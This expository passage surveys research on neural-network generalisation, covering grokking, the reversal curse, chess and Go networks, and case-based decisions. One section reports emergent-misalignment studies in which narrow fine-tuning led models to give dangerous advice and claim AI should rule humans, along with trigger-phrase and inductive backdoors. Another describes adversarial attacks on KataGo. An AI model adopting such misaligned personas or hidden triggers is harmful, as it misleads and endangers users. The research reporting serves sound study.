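These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of two o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The correct answer scores 1, only narrowly ahead of its neighbours at 0.87. With 113 positions the margin would be far narrower, 1 against 0.998. The network widens this margin by adding the scores from several clocks that run at different speeds. The table shows the effect of adding a second dial, on which each hour covers 150°, to the twelve-hour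 clock.

| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | Slow dial | Fast dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda's network used five of 56 possible frequencies. A sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. Deleting them reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. The deletions are the strongest evidence because they show that the network relies on these frequencies rather than merely containing traces of them.

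The pairs 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 leave the clock hands in the same position, so the network gives them similar representations even though they share no numbers. It does the same for pairs it never saw in training. The network therefore does generalise by grouping, but that description is incomplete because arithmetic, not resemblance between the inputs, determines which group a pair belongs to.

Nanda and colleagues found that the abrupt improvement had a gradual cause. They tracked the clock frequencies separately from everything else and found three phases. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the clocks while still relying on memory, and finally lost the memorised answers as weight decay shrank them. Accuracy on new pairs jumped in the last phase, after the clocks were in place. Grokking did not occur in their experiments without weight decay or a similar penalty.

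*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes a reason why the clocks replace memorisation. A memorising component has to store each example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the clocks need the same weights however many pairs there are. Once the training set is large enough, the clocks produce the same confidence with smaller weights, and weight decay then favours them. If this is right, a network that has learned the clocks should go back to memorising when its training continues on a small enough set, and the researchers observed this.

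Later work extended the finding to other tasks and networks. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the method of analysis. For example, modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before repeating. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. The network works on such exponents, so it multiplies by adding on a clock whose numbers are in a different order. Its computation looks orderly when the analyst puts the numbers in that order. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and periodic features in a network that generates a picture of the answer, at least when each number had only one picture.

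### Different solutions from different random starts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested whether every network trained on a task learns the same procedure. If so, a researcher could understand them all by studying one. They used group multiplication, which includes modular addition as a special case. In their main example, the network was given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

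The network represented each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplied the matrices for the two inputs, and chose the answer whose matrix best matched the product. Several families of matrices would work. The simplest assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, which narrows the answer to 60 candidates. Another uses four-by-four matrices and identifies the exact answer. The main network learned the first family after about 250 passes through the data and the second after about 50,000. Together they explained 85 per cent of the variation in its output scores, and removing the other 15 per cent left the loss unchanged.

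Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starts and designs used the same general method but different matrices. The networks also varied in how many families they learned and in what order. Knowing a network's general method is therefore not enough to tell which components it has learned.

Even the outline of the algorithm these networks learn is open to dispute. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined networks trained on the same kind of task and described an algorithm based on smaller groups inside the large one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers the different mechanisms.

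Each of these tasks has an exact rule and a small, finite set of possible inputs. The networks also trained on the same data thousands of times, with a penalty on large weights. The results show that gradient descent on labelled examples can produce a procedure that computes the answer. We can't infer from them how often this happens on messy data, where a short exact rule may not exist.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

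Planetary motion is a harder test, and the law behind it is known. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applied to problems that Kepler's description couldn't address. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits learns something closer to Kepler's description or to Newton's law.

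Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On systems outside its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions were poor, although a model that had already organised orbits by mass and distance should need few examples.

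To see what rule the model was following, the researchers fine-tuned it on forces from a larger set of solar systems and used software to find a formula that fit its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same software found the correct law every time when it was applied to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

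The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass, which could explain why the model got the law wrong. Vafa and colleagues gave the model two force values from every test system, which should have let it work out the effect of the masses, leaving only distance to vary. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the law it implied was still wrong.

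Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. The researchers trained models to predict the next move, then tested whether the models treated different orders of play that led to the same board the same way in new tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71, so training had not helped the transformer, though it did help recurrent networks. Every type of model, however, made more similar predictions for two different boards if they allowed the same legal moves. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, a model often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The models had grouped positions by what the training labels required, and predicting those labels required little distinction between boards with the same legal moves.

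Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbital failure to design choices. Vafa's model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found only a rough map of space in the model's representations, in which a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. That map was too inaccurate for the model to compute a force that depends on distance.

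Liu and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on plain coordinates, adding some noise to make their predictions more stable. They also varied the inductive bias by changing how many past positions a transformer could use. With 100 positions, it learned a model like Kepler's. The size and shape of the ellipse could be read from its internal numbers almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed and the transformer learned a model like Newton's, from which the force could be read with an R² of 0.999.

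This partly qualifies Rothschild's remark that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observation. Newton's law gives the next position from the last two, so a researcher who limits the model to two positions has already supplied an important fact about the law. The researcher also has to know which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues showed that the force could be read from the network, not that the network would use it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had asked.

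The ellipse-fitting models also predicted better, because a long record averages out noise. Anyone who chose between the two kinds of model by prediction error would have chosen the one without the force law.

### Links that run in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler test of linking in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a fictional person is the composer of a fictional piece. The models could complete a fact in the order they had learned it, but when asked who composed the piece, they were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one.

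This happens largely because the models are trained to predict the next token. When the name comes first, training adjusts what the model predicts after the name, but doesn't teach it to predict the name after the title. The living-things network in the previous section had the same limitation, since it learned to produce properties from names and had no output for names. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that in simplified transformers, strengthening the weights from A to B need not strengthen those from B to A.

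The models could answer the reversed question when the sentence "A is B" was in the prompt, so they had the relevant logic. They failed when the fact was stored only in their weights. This failure bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that an associative network could have one ability without the ability that naturally goes with it, because a model had learned a fact in one direction only.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but named the celebrity from the parent in only 33 per cent. This result is harder to interpret than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order occurred in the training text. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) later reduced the problem by adding copies of the training text with the words in reverse order and names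 kept intact. The reversal curse therefore comes from left-to-right training on text that gives facts in only one order, and is not a fixed limit on neural networks.

### One mechanism for inference and false association

Models sometimes infer facts that no training example contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues found it unreliable, especially in smaller models.

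In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the same mechanism produces sound inferences and false ones. If a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris, it may predict that Raul speaks French. If it instead learns that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, it may predict that Raul codes in Java. They found both effects when they fine-tuned five language models on facts about fictional people.

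A small table illustrates the mechanism. (It simplifies their proof, which concerns one layer of a transformer and the logarithmic loss.)

| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

A network with a single weight matrix leaves the unknown cell at 0 and so makes no inference about Raul, just as the shallow network in the previous section did not extend the canary's new property to other items. This solution also has the smaller sum of squared weights, which is 3 if the cell is 0 and 4 if it is 1.

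With two layers, a different solution has the smallest sum of squared weights. For a given table, the smallest possible sum is twice the sum of its singular values, which measured the strength of each mode in the previous section. With a 0 in the unknown cell, the table needs two modes and the minimum is 4.47. With a 1, it needs only one mode ("people in Paris code in Java") and the minimum is 4. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends towards solutions with a small sum, so it fills the cell with a 1. Similarly, in Huang's experiments, a small transformer with two separate matrices at the relevant point made the inference, and one with the two merged into a single matrix did not.

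This calculation doesn't depend on what the columns mean. "Speaks French" and "codes in Java" give identical numbers, so the network has no basis for favouring either inference unless other examples provide one. If the data include a third Parisian who doesn't code in Java, the minimising value for Raul's cell falls from 1 to about 0.31. Varied data therefore weaken a false association, but only if someone includes the exceptions.

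The evidence on Java is stronger than that on French. The text a language model is trained on before fine-tuning links Paris with French very often, so that earlier training may partly explain a correct answer about Raul.

### How far a narrow lesson spreads

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should rule over humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were like this, compared with almost none of the original model's. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

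In a control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The broad change in behaviour disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. In another version, the assistant in the training data wrote flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present, and the trained model misbehaved on other topics only when the phrase appeared.

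The usual interpretation is that the model already groups many kinds of text by the kind of character who would write them. Secretly harmful code fits a malicious or careless character, and fine-tuning on it strengthens that character everywhere, whereas code for a security class fits a helpful teacher. The new property spreads through shared representations, as with the canary's enzyme, but here pretraining built the groups and fine-tuning only added the property.

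Later work by the same group fits this reading. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by citing the telegraph as a recent invention. They also trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, none of which was enough to identify him on its own. This model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. Removing suspicious examples would not have prevented this, because no single example was suspicious.

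In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a direction in the model's internal numbers that was active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that the direction affects misalignment. But "persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the texts that activate the direction, and a direction for harmful content in general might have much the same effects.

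One rival explanation is that fine-tuning wears away the earlier training that made the model well behaved. Betley and colleagues found evidence against this by comparing their model with one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Their model refused such requests far more often, yet gave worse answers to innocent questions. Some of the effect may also depend on the form of the text rather than its moral character, since the models misbehaved more often when they had to answer in a format resembling code. The explanations based on character and format can both be partly right, because a model may link the new behaviour to both.

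Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in openly available models by training them on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The effect therefore does not depend on code or on one company's model. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. These studies mostly score short answers to chosen questions, using another language model as the judge. They show that the change is broad, but not that the models pursue harmful aims consistently over a long task.

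### Why one grouping wins

Turner, Soligo and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects (*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, 2025). Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice did not achieve this, so they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back towards general misalignment. The generally misaligned model fitted the training data as well as the narrow one did, with smaller changes to the weights, and random disturbances damaged it less.

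Efficiency in this sense also favoured the clocks over memorised sums and the rule about Parisians over a blank cell. Which solution is more efficient depends on the network's design and on what it already contains. In a pretrained model that already represents malicious characters, one adjustment to that representation may require less change than learning to distinguish medicine from everything else.

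Another candidate explanation is the number of weight settings that produce each solution. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) illustrates this with simple loss functions of two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², it is below 0.0001 only in a small disc around zero, which covers about 0.008 per cent of the square of possible weights. If the loss is a²b², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and the region below 0.0001 covers about 5.6 per cent of the square, some 700 times as much. A solution of the second type is therefore much easier to find. According to theorems in singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies the shapes of such regions, these shapes govern generalisation for a learner that averages over all weight settings in proportion to how well they fit. Levine notes that it is an open question whether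 they also predict where gradient descent ends up.

The training data can override either preference, as the security class did for flawed code. But researchers have to know which wrong grouping to rule out, and they can't learn that from the loss on the existing examples. Even for group multiplication, where mathematicians can list all the candidate components, nobody can yet calculate the probability that a given random start will lead to a given set of them. Levine's survey lists this as an open problem.

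## Evidence from games on pattern recognition and strategic reasoning

In a game, the value of a move depends on how the other player responds. A pattern recogniser chooses the move that went with similar positions in its training data, while a strategic reasoner works out the likely reply to each move and picks the one that leaves it best off. The two often choose the same move, so a high win rate doesn't show which method a player is using. Their choices differ when a small change to the payoffs or the opponent makes a different move best but leaves the game looking much the same.

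### A test with one altered number

Suppose Anna chooses up or down. Ben sees her choice and answers left or right. The table gives what each of them receives.

| | Ben answers left | Ben answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes up | Anna 3, Ben 2 | Anna 0, Ben 1 |
| Anna goes down | Anna 2, Ben 2 | Anna 1, Ben 1 |

Ben does better with left whatever Anna does, so she should go up, which brings her 3, rather than down, which brings her 2. If Ben's payoff for up and right rises from 1 to 3 and the other seven payoffs, including all of Anna's, stay the same, Ben would answer up with right, leaving Anna with nothing. He would still answer down with left, so Anna should now go down and take 2.

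A pattern recogniser trained on games like the first table would group the second table with them and choose up, whereas a strategic reasoner would choose down. The reasoner's choice should also depend on how Ben decides. If Anna knows that Ben chooses left out of habit, whatever his payoffs, then up is best in both tables.

The test measures behaviour, and a learner's training method does not determine whether it will pass. A network trained on many different tables with correct answers might learn to compare the replies, much as the networks in the previous section learned to add on a clock. But a learner that had memorised both tables would pass without comparing anything, so a fair test needs many altered cases from outside the training data.

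Game programs usually work out replies by search, explicitly following possible moves and the answers to them. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so there are about 900 combinations of a move and a reply, and about 810,000 sequences of four moves. Chess engines explore a small part of the possible sequences and estimate who is winning where they stop.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess program that plays without search, using labels produced by search. They collected 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site. For every legal move in every position, they had Stockfish 16, a leading engine that uses search, estimate the player's chance of winning. The resulting 15.3 billion labels would have taken a single Stockfish process about 8,864 days to produce. They trained a transformer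 with 270 million weights to predict the label from the position and the move. To play, the program scores each legal move and makes the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without generating the opponent's replies.

The transformer reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required getting every move of a sequence right. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training set, so memorised positions can't explain the result.

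The chess model's rating against other programs was 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training labels reached 2713. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three points out of four. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the model rated lower against programs than against people: people resign lost games that programs play on, the ratings of the two pools of players don't quite match, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

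One of the transformer's failures came from its training labels, which gave all of Stockfish's forced wins the same score of 100 per cent and so didn't favour checkmate in three moves over checkmate in five. The transformer also had no record of its earlier moves. In overwhelmingly won positions it could drift from one winning plan to another, and sometimes it drew or even lost. To fix this, the researchers had the program play Stockfish's choice among the top five moves whenever the transformer and Stockfish both scored all five above 99 per cent. The ratings therefore include some help from a search engine in finishing won games. The transformer also couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, because its input showed little more than the current board.

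Other failures are more directly related to working out the opponent's replies. Strong players who reviewed the games found that when the transformer lost to another program, it was usually because of a single tactical blunder. In one game, the transformer strongly favoured giving up a rook for a knight, which Stockfish rated as a mistake. On the transformer's next move, after the opponent had replied, its evaluation matched Stockfish's. Explicitly examining that reply beforehand might have changed its choice.

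Search makes a network that already plays well much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, had a rating of 2292 on its own and 2858 when it guided 400 steps of search. A network may also do some of the same computation as search across its layers. With the number of weights held roughly constant, a small transformer solved 55 per cent of puzzles with two layers and 81 per cent with 16. This is only weak evidence, since four layers did worse than two and 32 did no better than 16.

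The type of label also affected playing strength. When each model was trained on 40 million examples, the one that learned only which move Stockfish preferred was rated about 250 points lower than those that learned estimated chances of winning. A label that names only the best move contains no information about how bad the other moves are.

### Changing the rules of chess

Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces and keeps the other rules almost unchanged. When Ruoss and colleagues tested a smaller version of their transformer on it, the model's rating against programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539.

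Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a transformer's ability to choose legal moves carried over to very strange boards, but its ability to choose good moves did not. They trained the transformer, which has 270 million weights, on the moves chosen by the chess engine Stockfish, after removing every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. On the kinds of position removed, the transformer still chose legal moves at least 97 per cent of the time. On invented boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent of its moves were legal, but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice, compared with 56 per cent on ordinary positions.

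They also let the transformer play whole games on Lichess and in tournaments against five deliberately weakened engines.

| Game | What changes | Legal moves | Lichess rating | Share of players it outranked | Place among six in engine tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Nothing | 99.9% | 1550 | 48.5% | 3rd |
| Chess960 | Starting order of the back-row pieces | 99.4% | 1571 | 42.9% | 5th |
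| Horde | White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black must capture them all | 96.0% | 1178 | 8.4% | 6th |

In Chess960, the transformer did almost as well against people on Lichess as it did in standard chess, but it dropped two places against engines. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so the shuffled starting position handicaps both sides. An engine searches equally well from any starting position. If they are right, games against opponents that share a pattern recogniser's weakness will understate that weakness.

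Horde is closest to the altered payoff table, because Black has a new goal. It is a harsh test, though, because the transformer's input described the board but not the new goal, so even a capable reasoner would have had to guess it from the missing king. The transformer won more games as Black than as White, which Mészáros and colleagues treat as a sign of some adaptation. But capturing pawns usually helps in ordinary chess too, so the transformer could have achieved the same result by playing as it would in ordinary chess.

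### Looking inside a chess network

A network that never searches explicitly might still look ahead as it processes a position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela's network with its external search switched off. Leela's developers had trained the network by supervised learning on records of searches guided by an earlier network. This fits Rothschild's description of game programs as supervised learners, with the important addition that the labels came from search.

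Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network has a separate list of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer, so the researchers could check whether the numbers for h4 mattered to its choice of the knight move.

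The researchers used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second version with a small change that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran both versions through Leela, then reran the original, replacing the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the changed version. If the probability of the correct move fell sharply, the replaced numbers had carried information Leela needed.

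In the middle layers, the square where White's second move would land was unusually important. At layer 10, replacing the numbers for that square reduced the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p/(1 − p)) where p is the move's probability, by an average of 1.88. A reduction of that size turns a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

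The researchers also found a component in layer 12, called an attention head, that often passed information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Setting that one connection to zero typically did more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. In a third test, a simple classifier using the network's internal numbers predicted where White's second move would land in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of classifier on an untrained network.

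The interventions show that this network used information about a later move in choosing the first one. They don't show how often it does so, because Jenner and colleagues had selected positions where looking ahead was likely to help. The researchers also found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply, although a strategic reasoner is defined by working out replies. They suggest that the reply may have been too obvious in these puzzles. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent moved to the square that White had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

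Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that classifiers could detect information about the opponent's replies, but patching gave no sign that this information directly affected the choice of move. He found evidence of look-ahead up to the seventh move of a sequence, counting both sides' moves, though the evidence for the seventh move was faint. He also studied 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Changing the board on squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. This is closer to comparing alternatives than anything in the earlier study.

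Cruz's results also limit the claim, because the attention head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, and less in other kinds of sequence. A general search procedure would apply the same steps to every position. The evidence fits a collection of look-ahead mechanisms for different types of position, and pattern recognition may determine when each one is used.

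### When the network finds the move and rejects it

A network can also look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen at each layer if the later layers had added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. Using tests modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues, they found that look-ahead operated in these positions much as it did in solved ones.

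Most of the forgotten solutions required a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues compared the layers using standard measures of features such as king safety, and found that later layers increasingly favoured safe play. To test whether this caused the errors, they shifted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 that it had previously missed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

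Caution is probably a good rule in most of the positions the network trained on. A puzzle with a winning sacrifice resembles many positions in which a sacrifice loses, so the habit learned from those positions can outweigh a correct calculation about the puzzle. Anna would make the same kind of mistake if she worked out that Ben would answer right and went up anyway.

An error of this kind can occur even when a single move decides the game. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which a newer Leela network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8 per cent and checkmate in one move only 28.8 per cent. The paper traces the error to the network having overestimated one pawn's defensive role. This is a single case study, so it illustrates a possible cause but does not show how common that cause is.

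Pattern recognition sometimes works better than search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a position with a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can never break down. Leela's network recognises the fortress, while leading search-based engines miss it. A search that stops after a limited number of moves may detect only that one side has more pieces, because it doesn't look far enough ahead to show that the extra pieces can't force a win.

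Search corrects the network's choice in most forgotten puzzles, but it depends on an accurate estimate of who is winning. Leela's second output provides this estimate, and in 97 per cent of these puzzles it rated the position after the correct move more highly than the position after the move the network chose. The estimate therefore favours the correct move once the search examines it, and Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovered the solutions when it had enough time.

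### Rings of stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, plays better than any human. Like Leela, it combines a neural network with search, and it learned mainly from games against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat the Go program KataGo. Their most effective program wins by exploiting a specific mistake rather than by playing Go well in general. It leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounds the ring, which KataGo fails to protect until it is too late. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to do this without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the weakness is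 not peculiar to one network's weights.

The capture rule is the same for a ring as for any other group, so a player who applied it would count the empty points next to the ring and notice the danger. KataGo's network appears to have learned to judge safety in a way that agrees with the rule on ordinary shapes but fails on rings, probably because threatened rings were rare in its training games. The collector's mushroom model failed in a similar way, as two features predicted the labels equally well and no training example separated them.

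Search did not fully repair the fault, since the attack succeeded even when KataGo used up to 10 million search steps per move. In programs of this type, the network guides which moves the search examines and estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore moves that would save it, and it scores positions in which the ring is doomed as good ones. The search reveals the error only when it reaches the capture. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, by contrast, the network chose the wrong move but usually estimated correctly who was winning, so more search could correct the choice.

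KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from that attacker too. Another attacker then won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps. This second attacker used a larger, longer ring with a different shape inside. The change makes little difference to correct play, and people handle it easily.

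The defence had some effect, since these win rates were lower than those of the original attack on an undefended KataGo. But adding examples of particular rings taught the network only about similar rings, so it remained vulnerable to others. A rule that covered all rings might have been harder to evade, but the training procedure did not ensure that the network would learn one.

### Language models and altered games

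Altered games are a fairer test of a language model than of a chess network, because only the language model can be given the new rules as text. They still need careful design, because the language model's training text contains so many discussions of famous games.

Take the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In a common version, both receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other receives nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, and a great many texts say so. Now raise the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. If the other player cooperates with probability p, then:

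cooperating brings 6p
defecting brings 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Cooperating is now better whenever p is greater than one half, so a reasoner will consider what the other player is likely to do. A model that has merely linked the story to the answer "defect" will miss the change.

Next-token prediction can by itself produce considerable skill at a familiar game. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had trained to predict text and then to follow instructions. Given the written record of the game so far, it reached a rating of 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles. They left out GPT-4 because in an earlier test it had struggled to complete games without illegal moves. Both results concern standard chess, which is common in text, so they don't show how either model would play if the rules changed.

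Developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers reached through written steps. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to search, with the language model proposing lines of thought much as Leela's network proposes moves. A model that writes out Ben's possible replies before answering for Anna is more likely to detect the altered number. However, this training can also reward a familiar shortcut if the practice problems rarely include cases where the shortcut fails.

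Some evidence suggests that such shortcuts persist. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek and colleagues (2025) found that leading models often failed simplified versions of tasks they otherwise did well. Mészáros and colleagues infer that the models had probably memorised strategies and could not adapt them. If so, reinforcement learning had not reliably removed the problem by 2025. But the tasks tested reasoning in general, without focusing on an opponent's replies, and developers have since replaced the models.

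To separate the effects of the two kinds of training, researchers would need to test one model on the same altered games before and after its reinforcement learning. They could change only the numbers, then only the story. A model that recognises patterns would tend to change its answers with the story, whereas one that reasons would change them with the numbers. Researchers could also ask the model to predict the other player's reply, which would show whether it fails to foresee the reply or foresees it but fails to act on it. Sandmann and colleagues found the second fault in Leela.

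### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

Inventing new games also limits the use of memorised strategies. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

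A model's score on such games depends partly on the harness, the software that passes each new screen to the model and sends the model's actions back to the game. A harness may also manage the model's context, the text and other information available to it at each step.

Context management plausibly matters a lot in these games. If a model discovers on its tenth move that a certain object opens a door, it can use that fact on its hundredth move only if the fact is still in its context or in a summary. The same model could therefore score differently with a different harness, the software that manages its context, so a fair comparison between models needs the same harness for all of them.

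A high score would be strong evidence against the claim that AI systems can only repeat strategies for games they already know. It would be much weaker evidence about supervised learning, because frontier models also learn by reinforcement and can reason in writing before each action. They can also try something in the game, observe the result and revise their plan, which Ruoss's chess transformer could not do. A score for the whole system does not show how much each of these contributed. Success at discovering a game's rules also does not establish that a model can anticipate an opponent who is reasoning about the model in turn.

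## Why predicting an outcome differs from choosing an action

A model trained on hospital records can estimate how likely a patient is to survive, given what usually happens to similar patients. A doctor choosing a treatment instead needs to know the patient's chance of survival under each available option. She could try to estimate this by comparing how similar past patients did with and without the treatment. This can work well, but it can also favour the worse option, even with unlimited records.

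### Choosing by similar past cases

Two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, turned this way of choosing into a formula. A case consists of a problem q, the act a that someone chose, and the result r. When a new problem p comes up, the decision maker gives each act the score

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

and chooses the act with the highest score. The sum runs over the past cases in which someone chose act a. The number s(p, q) measures how similar the old problem is to the new one, and u(r) measures how good the result was.

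If the similarity s is 1 for problems in the same group and 0 for all others, the formula adds up an act's past results within the group. A neural network can supply finer similarities. Suppose it has one output for each act, and we train each output's weights, starting from zero, on the cases in which someone chose that act. After one step of gradient descent on the squared error, the output for a new problem is proportional to the sum of the act's past results, each multiplied by the dot product of the old and new problems' representations. This is the case-based formula with the dot product as s.

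The theory does not specify how to choose the similarities. In *Empirical Similarity*, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Lieberman propose estimating them from past observations, much as a supervised learner learns its representations from examples.

The following invented records cover 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treated most of the severe patients and few of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
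|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 200 | 190 (95%) | 800 | 720 (90%) |
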